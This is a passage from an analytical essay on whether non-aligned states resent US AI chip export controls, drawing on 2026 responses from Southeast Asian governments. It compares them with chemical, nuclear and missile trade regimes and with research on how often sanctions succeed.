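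A middle-tier government could double its cap by agreeing to align its export controls and technology security with American policy, and large companies could apply for their own allowances. The middle tier included Singapore, Malaysia, India, Brazil, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It also included Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

Some of the most open objections came from American allies. The European Commission said it was concerned about the chip restrictions on some EU members, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, also protested. Both objected to ranking below countries they considered their equals, rather than to American power or the treatment of China. A state can therefore resent a chip restriction without seeing it as containment.

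The Trump administration agreed with part of this complaint. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Trump visited the Gulf that week and announced a huge AI data-centre project in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could expect many more chips from its own deal with the US than the rule's cap would have allowed.

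The United States never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have aligned their export controls with US controls to get a higher cap on chips. Enforcement would have been a close test of whether non-aligned states join an arrangement they resent in order to get chips.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026 and imposed new restrictions. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a buyer in China or another restricted country.

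The rule also limits remote access, in which a customer rents computing power over the internet. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. Officials will judge these applications case by case.

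The US made a more specific case for the five-country licence than it had for the tiers. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) puts the alleged shipments at more than $7.5 billion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials, investigating at the FBI's request, raided the company's local subsidiary and found server racks without processors.

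But Washington also had domestic reasons to act. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the Commerce Department as rushing to appear tough after news stories that it had ignored smuggling. A government in Southeast Asia could accept that diversion was a real problem and still think that American politics had determined when and how severely Washington responded.

The rule looks less neutral because it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, from needing a country licence if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption has a plausible security purpose, because the US government can inspect and punish American companies more easily, but it also gives those companies an advantage over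 local rivals.

The rule gives the five governments little guidance on regaining their old position. The bureau's summary explains how officials could add countries to the list, but not how a country could come off it. The bureau also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American export control system. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the bureau invited comments for another 60 days and could still revise it.

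### How governments and companies responded

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that her government was "prepared". Ang quotes her as saying, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods", and promising closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment. English-language coverage includes little about the Brazilian government's response.

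Malaysia said the most, and its position hardened over three weeks. It had required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025. On 13 November 2026, three days before the new rule, its trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had unlawfully re-exported chips from Malaysia. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani then said that data-centre operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it had a lot to lose from a dispute over chips.

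Johari also asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services data centres could provide to third parties, The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. The answer would affect every Malaysian operator that rents computing power to Chinese customers. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the United States officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

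On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position lets the United States decide what its own companies may sell, but not whom Malaysia may do business with. It would protect Chinese investors, among others.

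Five days later Anwar told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the impact, because the restrictions could affect tens of thousands of Malaysian jobs. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the issue also came up when he met Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The two governments could coordinate a response, but neither had announced one.

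Companies had narrower concerns. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the data-centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. Digital Realty is American and could qualify for the exemption from the country licence, so her calm response is weak evidence of how a Malaysian operator would feel.

None of these official replies repeated Beijing's charge that the rule was economic coercion. This is some evidence that the governments did not see it that way, but officials in places such as Singapore and Bangkok have an incentive to hide any suspicion of containment. Their governments were asking for licences from the United States, which had just threatened countries that failed to cooperate. Chinese officials have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate their suspicion.

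### Singapore signs a declaration and needs a licence

The day before the rule appeared, Singapore joined an American-led agreement to protect the technology behind AI. According to a State Department release carried by Targeted News Service, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

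All ten belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership that the United States launched in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. In the declaration they agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security. They also adopted a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and promised to work together to protect them. The State Department said this gave the partnership "a common baseline and a path to act on it", as The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) quotes it. (The department refers to AI as "super intelligence", as American agencies now do under an executive order.)

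The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the chip rule, is also dated 15 November. It says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The State Department was therefore welcoming Singapore as a partner in protecting AI technology while other parts of the government were preparing to list it as a place where that technology leaked.

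In a careful joint statement, two Singapore ministries said the country took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. The ministries were also discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They promised to safeguard legitimate companies' continued access to advanced chips and computing power.

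In June a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with "trusted partners", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). Singapore later asked for its own companies to be treated as trusted, without disputing that the United States should sort countries by trust.

Singapore signed what the United States asked it to sign and became subject to a new restriction a day later. A government considering a treaty could likewise join and still not get access, which is a reason to lower *q*, the believed chance of access.

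Singapore's case is limited evidence about how a treaty would work, because the declaration was not a treaty that promised chips to states that joined. The United States broke no published commitment to Singapore, and the Megaspeed case gave it a reason to act that was unrelated to the signing. If a treaty included a written right of access to chips, a party in Singapore's position could at least appeal to that right.

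### Why India, Qatar and the UAE signed

Like Singapore, the signatories Qatar and the UAE still needed permission to buy American AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the United States restored its older licence requirements for certain groups of countries after the Diffusion Rule ended. Both states are in those groups. Of the four non-aligned signatories, apparently only India could buy the chips without a country licence.

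Public accounts of the signing describe what the countries agreed, but not why India, Qatar and the UAE signed, so we can only infer their motives. The most obvious motive for the two Gulf states is that they want large numbers of chips and need American approval to get them. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the initiative as an effort to stop unauthorised transfers and misuse. Signing requires little of a Gulf government and lets it show, before its next licence application, that it takes American worries about diversion seriously.

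Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* links India's decision to cooperation on semiconductors and competition with China. This is the newspaper's explanation, not the Indian government's, but it is plausible because India wants a chip industry and has its own rivalry with China, including a disputed border where soldiers on both sides died in 2020. After decades of restrictions on its nuclear trade, India may also prefer to be inside a group that decides who receives a sensitive technology.

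Pax Silica's direct benefits are modest. At a summit in June 2026, the United States offered $50 million in foreign assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to speed up the movement of valuable AI goods, and a training programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Shared among more than 20 countries, $50 million is tiny compared with what the Gulf states or Malaysia's investors are spending. Members probably benefit much more from good standing with the main supplier of AI chips.

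Signing also commits these governments to little, so it is limited evidence of their views. A state that disliked the idea of containing China could still sign a non-binding text about protecting supply chains.

### China's rival offer

China presents itself as the country that would not rank others. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes the same objection to Pax Silica, calling the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accusing them of blockading the AI supply chain.

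At a conference in July 2025, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan aimed largely at developing countries and announced a plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan promises help with computing infrastructure, training and open-source AI, and supports the UN as the main forum for setting rules.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports ten African and twelve Asian founders. By November the organization had 38 founding members, but China was the first to formally approve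 the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organization was not yet fully operational.

Indonesia and Brazil helped found the Chinese organization and are also on the American list of diversion risks. The American rule does not connect these two facts, and Singapore's place on the list suggests that the United States did not choose countries based on their loyalty. Officials in Jakarta or Brasília might still suspect a connection.

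American policy has given non-aligned states some reason to see AI trade restrictions as containment. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a US statement on AI, warning that those that also joined China's framework would lose their place in the American coalition. China Economic Review's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race* (2026), which relays the story from Reuters, names Kazakhstan, a potential source of critical minerals, as a country that had joined both. A non-aligned state would naturally want to join both, and a demand to choose would turn a dispute about chips into one about foreign policy.

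The Chinese offer requires little of members, because the organization's published aims are cooperation, governance and shared benefit, and do not include limits on members' AI or a duty to cut off trade with outsiders. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that the same states would reject a treaty with restrictions. Their signing of the San Francisco Declaration is also weak evidence that they would accept one.

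A UN vote in December 2021 gives a broader but older picture of opinion. The General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on the peaceful uses of technology in the context of international security. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states not to maintain restrictions that conflicted with their international obligations. Seventy-eight countries voted for it, 32 abstained, and 53, mainly the United States and its allies, voted against.

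The vote shows that export controls were unpopular with many developing countries before the AI chip controls began. But more countries opposed the resolution or abstained than supported it, even though its text was consistent with existing non-proliferation duties. The complaint was also about developing countries' own access to technology, so a government could support the resolution without caring whether the United States held China back.

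### China, rank or supply?

Non-aligned governments could object to a chip embargo because it targets China, because it ranks them below others, or because it makes their own supply uncertain. In the earlier formula, a state gains *d* − *c* + *qt* − *p* by joining a treaty. Losing Chinese customers or investors would raise the cost of complying, *c*. A lower rank would add to *p*, the humiliation or risk of joining. Uncertain supply would reduce *q*.

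Suppose access to chips is worth 100 points to a non-aligned state, which sees a 45 percent chance of getting them if it joins. The expected benefit is then 45 points. The treaty's duties subtract 40, after counting the safety gained from the state's own restraint, and 15 of that 40 is lost Chinese business. Its lower rank under the treaty subtracts another 10, so joining would leave the state 5 points worse off. These numbers are invented, but they show how better odds of getting chips, compensation for the lost business, or equal rank could each change the decision.

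| Change to the treaty | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| None | 45 − 40 − 10 = −5 |
| Equal treatment for companies from every party | 45 − 40 = 5 |
| A supply guarantee that raises the chance of access to 60 percent | 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 |
| Permission to keep Chinese customers who pose no danger | 45 − 25 − 10 = 10 |

The official responses of November and December 2026 point most clearly to concern about uncertain supply. Singapore promised to protect its companies' access, Malaysia asked what the licences required and then worried about jobs, and Indonesia asked about investment. These are the concerns of governments that have built an industry that depends on another country's chips. Clear licensing criteria and a commitment to keep supplying companies that met them would help these governments much more than a sympathetic speech from Washington.

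Governments also care about how their countries are ranked, although they complained about it more openly in 2025. The Diffusion Rule formally ranked countries, and even NATO members objected. The 2026 rule created a similar hierarchy by exempting American companies, and Singapore's request for trusted access was in effect a request for a higher rank. A treaty that applied the same test to every party's companies would remove this grievance, but American companies would have to give up their exemption.

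There is much less evidence that these governments object to containing China itself. Thailand and Singapore said they did not want to help anyone evade the controls, and India may welcome the controls. But Anwar's refusal to restrict non-American investors shows how such an objection could grow. If China stayed outside a treaty, the treaty's members might have to turn away Chinese customers as well as refuse to resell chips to China. Malaysia has accepted American limits on what American companies sell, but a treaty of that kind would require it to restrict its own business with China.

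## Did chemical and nuclear trade controls face the same charge?

The ozone treaty mostly covered coolants, solvents and aerosol gases, so it is a poor guide to how governments react when other states withhold something their armed forces could use. Chemical and nuclear controls are a closer comparison for AI chips. Critics attacked several of these controls as tools of the powerful, but usually complained of discrimination or monopoly rather than containment, and some of the fiercest critics later joined.

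Chemical controls allow a clearer comparison than nuclear ones because two arrangements restrict trade in many of the same goods. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that any state may join, while the Australia Group is a supplier club whose members decide whom to admit.

### A treaty with a trade ban

The CWC bans states from making, holding or using chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

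| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives with little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Banned |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | Allowed with a certificate until April 2000, then banned |
| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Allowed with a certificate |

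The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the Schedule 2 rule. For three years, a party could sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party only if the buyer's government certified that they were for permitted purposes and would not be passed on. The certificate also had to state the quantities and name the end users. After the three years, parties could neither sell these chemicals to non-parties nor buy any from them. The American regulations in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* applied the ban after 28 April 2000.

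Schedule 3 chemicals still need only the certificate, according to Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*. The treaty required parties to consider further measures after five years, but they never agreed on a ban. The strictest rules therefore apply to the chemicals with the least commercial value, whereas a chip embargo would apply them to the most valuable chips.

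Parties accepted heavy duties of their own. They had to destroy their chemical weapons and open their chemical industries to inspection. Even for the less dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant that makes more than 10 tonnes a year must admit inspectors up to twice a year, on 48 hours' notice.

It is hard to say how many states joined because of the trade ban. The Denver Journal of International Law and Policy reports that Hungary's ratification in late 1996, the 65th, started a 180-day countdown to the treaty's entry into force, and that 22 more countries ratified before the countdown ended. But the ban on trade in Schedule 2 chemicals was still three years away. Many of these governments probably hurried because the first parties would set up the new inspectorate and choose its governing council.

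There is better evidence that the ban influenced the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, campaigned for ratification and warned that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it the next day. The ban was not the only reason, since President Clinton and many senior military officers also backed the treaty. But it gave a powerful industry a reason to lobby for the treaty, even though its plants would be subject to inspection.

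The American case also helps explain why few governments saw the Schedule 2 ban as containment. The United States had helped write a rule that would have hurt its own exporters if the Senate had rejected the treaty. A chip embargo could hardly put the same pressure on the United States, because American companies design most of the chips.

India's behaviour is perhaps the strongest evidence that a critic of unequal arms control could accept this kind of trade ban. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, the politician Jaswant Singh (1998) attacked the nuclear treaties as discriminatory, but noted with approval that India was an original party to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He described India's approach as "comprehensive, universal, and nondiscriminatory". India also gave up weapons it had, declaring a chemical stockpile in 1997 and later destroying it. But chemical weapons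 mattered much less to India's defence than nuclear ones, so equal rules only partly explain why India accepted the ban.

### A supplier club for the same chemicals

In 1984 a UN team confirmed that Iraq had used nerve agent in its war with Iran, according to *Four Decades of the Australia Group* from IDSA, an Indian defence think tank. In response, several governments began to require export licences for ingredients of chemical weapons. Fifteen of them formed the Australia Group in 1985 to coordinate their licensing, and it now has 42 countries and the European Union as members (Australia Group, 2025).

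The group has no treaty. Members follow common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological agents, and each decides under its own law whether to license a sale. They admit new members by consensus. IDSA (2008) reports that they had by then admitted several former Soviet-bloc countries, including Poland and Ukraine, but not Russia.

All members of the Australia Group are also parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), according to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*. This overlap caused much of the resentment toward the group. Under the CWC, parties should not keep restrictions on each other's peaceful chemical trade that conflict with the treaty. Iran, Pakistan, India and other developing countries argued that a state that had joined, disarmed and accepted inspectors should not also need the approval of a private club of mostly rich exporters. Iran, whose soldiers had been the victims of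 the chemical attacks that led to the group's creation, became one of its most persistent critics.

In August 1992, as negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention were ending, Australia assured the critics on behalf of the Australia Group that members would review their controls with the aim of removing them for parties that fully complied with the convention. But the US Senate made ratification conditional on the president certifying that the group would continue and that the convention did not require its members to weaken their controls.

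At the CWC parties' annual conference in 2024, the Australian ambassador was still defending the Australia Group as a "cornerstone" of international rules (French, in *Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*). In *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs endorsed the view of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, that "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" were the best way to stop the spread of such weapons. The ministry urged the Australia Group and similar clubs to keep to their technical role and not to interfere with peaceful trade. This is much milder than the ministry's language about American chip controls.

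India had been among the critics, but it joined the Australia Group on 19 January 2018. India's disarmament ambassador in Geneva said membership would help strengthen supply chains in biotechnology and chemicals, according to The Wire's *India Enters Australia Group* (2018). India had also joined similar groups for missile technology in June 2016 and conventional arms in December 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Joins Australia Group* (2018). Indian officials hoped these memberships would help India get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had failed to agree on admitting it in June 2016.

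India could join the Australia Group without deciding that the group had always been fair. India had become a substantial chemical exporter, and a supplier group is much less objectionable to a country that helps decide who gets supplied. But a country cannot join if the members do not want it, and most of the group's critics are still outside.

### Was the treaty itself the difference?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Australia Group cover similar goods, and Australia sponsored both. *Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, an Australian account, argues that the CWC negotiations would not have ended in 1992 without a draft text that Australia supplied. Developing countries accepted the CWC while attacking the Australia Group, which Australia chaired, so distrust of Australia cannot explain why they treated the two differently.

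The comparison between the CWC and the Australia Group gives some support to the idea that states resent a control less when a treaty authorises it, but the two also differed in other ways. The CWC was open to all states and bound its sponsors to disarm. Its trade ban covered little commerce and, by 2000, applied to few important countries. The Australia Group also restricts equipment and biological materials, which matter more to a country trying to build a modern industry.

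The most important difference is probably whether joining the treaty ended the restriction. A non-party could escape the Schedule 2 ban by joining the CWC, but Australia Group members could still refuse orders from a party they distrusted, even if it complied with every article of the treaty. In the earlier notation, *q*, the believed chance of getting access after joining, was close to 1 for the treaty's own ban but much lower for goods that the Australia Group also controlled. A treaty on AI chips that left American export controls in place would reproduce this problem, however fair its own rules were.

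### The Baruch Plan and the American monopoly

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put atomic energy under international control. A group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the first version, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under it, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants, which would be spread among countries so that no state would have a decisive advantage if the arrangement broke down.

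Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his changes. Under his version, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and punishment could extend to atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only in later stages.

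Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up so little at the start that it could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process having lost almost nothing. A government that only wanted to keep its monopoly could have accepted the early stages as readily as a sincere one, so accepting them would have proved little about American motives.

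On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. Gromyko's plan asked the United States to take the main risk first, as Baruch's had asked the Soviet Union, because the Americans would have had to disarm before anyone could reliably check on the Soviet Union.

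In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device to maintain the American monopoly. Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its bombs to coerce other countries into accepting the plan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But in April the US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), had written in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that the Soviets knew the American system of government would not allow atomic power to be used as pressure. Like Acheson three years later, he assumed the other side could see America's good intentions.

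Other governments did not share Moscow's objection. Smith reported that Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Mexico and Nationalist China announced their approval in June. At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council, the plan had effectively failed.

The terms gave the Soviet Union real grounds for suspicion, but suspicion was probably not what kept it out. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before he saw Baruch's terms. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses documents from Stalin's files to show how carefully Soviet leaders managed their public position. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification.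 Molotov soon proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet offer, and Stalin approved. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

American sincerity was also doubtful by then. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning any one of several causes would have been enough. A fairer sequence might have embarrassed Moscow more, but there is little reason to think it would have persuaded Stalin to join.

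### India's test and "nuclear apartheid"

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, explicitly treated states unequally. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other party had to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

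India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Russo-American Duopoly. Implications of Non-Proliferation*, the Indian journalist Girilal Jain saw the draft treaty as a new expression of the two superpowers' old wish to preserve their near monopoly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The main exporters responded by coordinating their sales through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, dates the group to that year and counts 48 participants. Like the Australia Group, the NSG is a club of suppliers, but the Soviet Union was a founding member, so it was never simply a Western bloc holding back its Cold War rival. From 1992 its members refused to sell reactors or fuel to any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless international inspectors had access to all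 of that state's nuclear facilities. India could not meet this condition while keeping a weapons programme.

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998. Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs* that autumn. He wrote that the five recognised powers and the allies they protected enjoyed security that other countries were expected to do without, and called this "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". He thought the parties to the NPT had made this division permanent by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He also asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it worked for Western countries.

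Singh also objected to a rule meant to press India into joining another treaty, the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. The ban could take effect only once 44 named countries, including India, had joined. He called this rule coercive and argued that a treaty could not impose obligations on a state that had refused it. India has not joined, and the ban has not entered into force.

Singh was defending nuclear tests his government had just carried out, so he had a motive to present them as a matter of principle. But India had made the same complaint long before the tests. It called for a non-discriminatory nuclear treaty in 1965, and it did join the chemical treaty, whose rules were the same for every country.

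He gave an equally old reason that concerned security rather than fairness. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons with Chinese help. India might well have stayed outside the NPT even if nobody had resented the treaty's terms, because joining would have required it to disarm while two rivals had nuclear weapons. The Indian case is therefore much weaker evidence that resentment keeps states out of treaties than the phrase "nuclear apartheid" suggests.

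In September 2008, with strong American backing, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade, although India had neither joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor given up its nuclear weapons. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Pakistan has never received such an exemption.

The waiver somewhat resembles the ozone treaty's exemption for states that complied without joining, except that India still did not comply with the nuclear treaty's central rule. Denying nuclear trade may have slowed India's programme, but it did not bring India into that treaty. A large country facing a chip embargo could conclude that suppliers will eventually make an exception for a state they want as a partner.

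### How China went from critic to member

China once attacked the NPT more fiercely than India did. Peking Review (1969), a government magazine, said that the United States and the Soviet Union had "concocted" the treaty to maintain their nuclear monopoly and to push "nuclear colonialism". China took this position even though the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it in 2004. A Chinese vice minister called the admission a tremendous contribution to non-proliferation, according to China Daily's *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004).

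The NPT was still as unequal in 1992, but China's position had changed. It had nuclear weapons and could keep them, so the inequality worked in its favour. It also wanted to repair its reputation after its army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, say it was no coincidence that China became more cooperative while trying to remake its image.

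Criticism from developing countries and neighbours seems to have particularly influenced China. By early 1996 it was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Japan had frozen grant aid in protest, and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had complained about tests near their borders. When China announced a halt that July, it said the decision was partly a response to "the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states". It signed the test ban soon afterwards, although its weapons scientists had deep reservations. Gill and Medeiros call this the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons under verification.

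Money mattered more for the NSG. Zaborsky reported in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* (2004) that China planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 nuclear power reactors over a decade. American officials had tied nuclear cooperation to China's export record and its NSG membership. But joining did not end every dispute, as China insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the group's guidelines would have forbidden, arguing that it had announced them three weeks before it became a member.

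The Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier club that seven Western-aligned countries founded in 1987, comes closest to fitting the charge of containment. Zaborsky describes China as one of the club's original targets. China condemned it and kept selling missile technology abroad, and Washington had imposed missile sanctions on China ten times by 2004. Yet China applied to join that year, even if its leaders still saw the club as an instrument against them. It hoped to launch American satellites again and take part in international space projects.

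The members never admitted China. NewsMobile (2018) still listed it as a non-member, and in 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only "contact" with the group. Admission might also have brought China less than it wanted. Zaborsky notes that Brazil joined hoping for space technology, but the United States then pressed it to curb its rocket programme. Brazil found, as Singapore did after signing the San Francisco Declaration, that joining did not guarantee access.

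### Which regimes did the critics join?

How harshly a government complained was a poor predictor of whether it later joined. China accused the NPT's founders of colonialism but later became a party. Whether a government joined depended more on what it would have to give up and whether the members would let it in.

| Critic and regime | What joining required | What joining offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
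| Soviet Union, Baruch Plan | Submit its atomic programme to control while the United States still had bombs | American disarmament at a later stage | Refused |
| China, NPT | Not helping others to build nuclear weapons | Recognition as a nuclear power | Joined in 1992 |
| China, NSG | Limits on nuclear exports | Better access to foreign reactors | Joined in 2004 |
| China, missile club | Limits on missile exports | Satellite launches and space projects | Sought entry in 2004, not admitted |
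| India, NPT | Giving up nuclear weapons | Nuclear trade | Never joined; received a waiver in 2008 |
| India, Australia Group | Common export controls | Standing as a trusted supplier | Joined in 2018 |

The critics refused to join when doing so put at risk a weapon they thought essential to their security, and joined when they could keep it. In the earlier arithmetic, the burden of complying, *c*, explains these decisions better than the humiliation of joining, *p*. The two are hard to separate, though, because the regimes that required critics to give up the most were also the most unequal.

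Unequal status did not always stop a state from joining. Brazil had also called the NPT discriminatory, but it joined in 1998 as a state barred from having nuclear weapons. By then it had ended its nuclear rivalry with Argentina, so it had much less to lose than India by renouncing the bomb.

A government's rank could also change its view of the rules. China once called the NPT colonial, but now says that strengthening it should be the "goal and criterion" of the NSG's work. Because the group decides by consensus, China can use that standard to keep out India, which has not joined the treaty and makes much the same complaint about it as China once did.

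The AI proposals would put China in very different positions. The MIRI draft would make it a founding member with a veto, giving it at least as high a rank as it has under the NPT. But the draft would also require China to stop developing its most advanced AI, which might be as hard for Beijing to accept as nuclear disarmament was for India. The United States would have to stop too, whereas the NPT would have required India to renounce nuclear weapons while letting China keep its own. If only American allies founded Belfield's agreement, it would look more like the missile club, which began with China as a target and still had not admitted China twenty years after it asked to join.

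## Do states stay out of agreements whose restrictions they resent?

China and India both joined regimes they had once condemned, but a handful of chemical and nuclear cases is too few to show how often resentment leads to refusal. Research on economic sanctions, which covers far more cases, finds that they work between about a quarter and just over half of the time, depending on what counts as success. Hardly any government welcomes sanctions, so they would almost never work if resentment usually led to refusal.

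### How often do sanctions work?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), now in its third edition with 174 case studies, is the source of the best-known dataset on sanctions. An earlier edition found that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. Hufbauer has defended the findings, but acknowledged in the online magazine Cato Unbound that success is "in the eye of the beholder".

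Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, compiled a newer dataset of 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policy. They could establish the outcome of 1,024 cases and counted successes under three definitions rather than one.

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
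|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The state applying pressure achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

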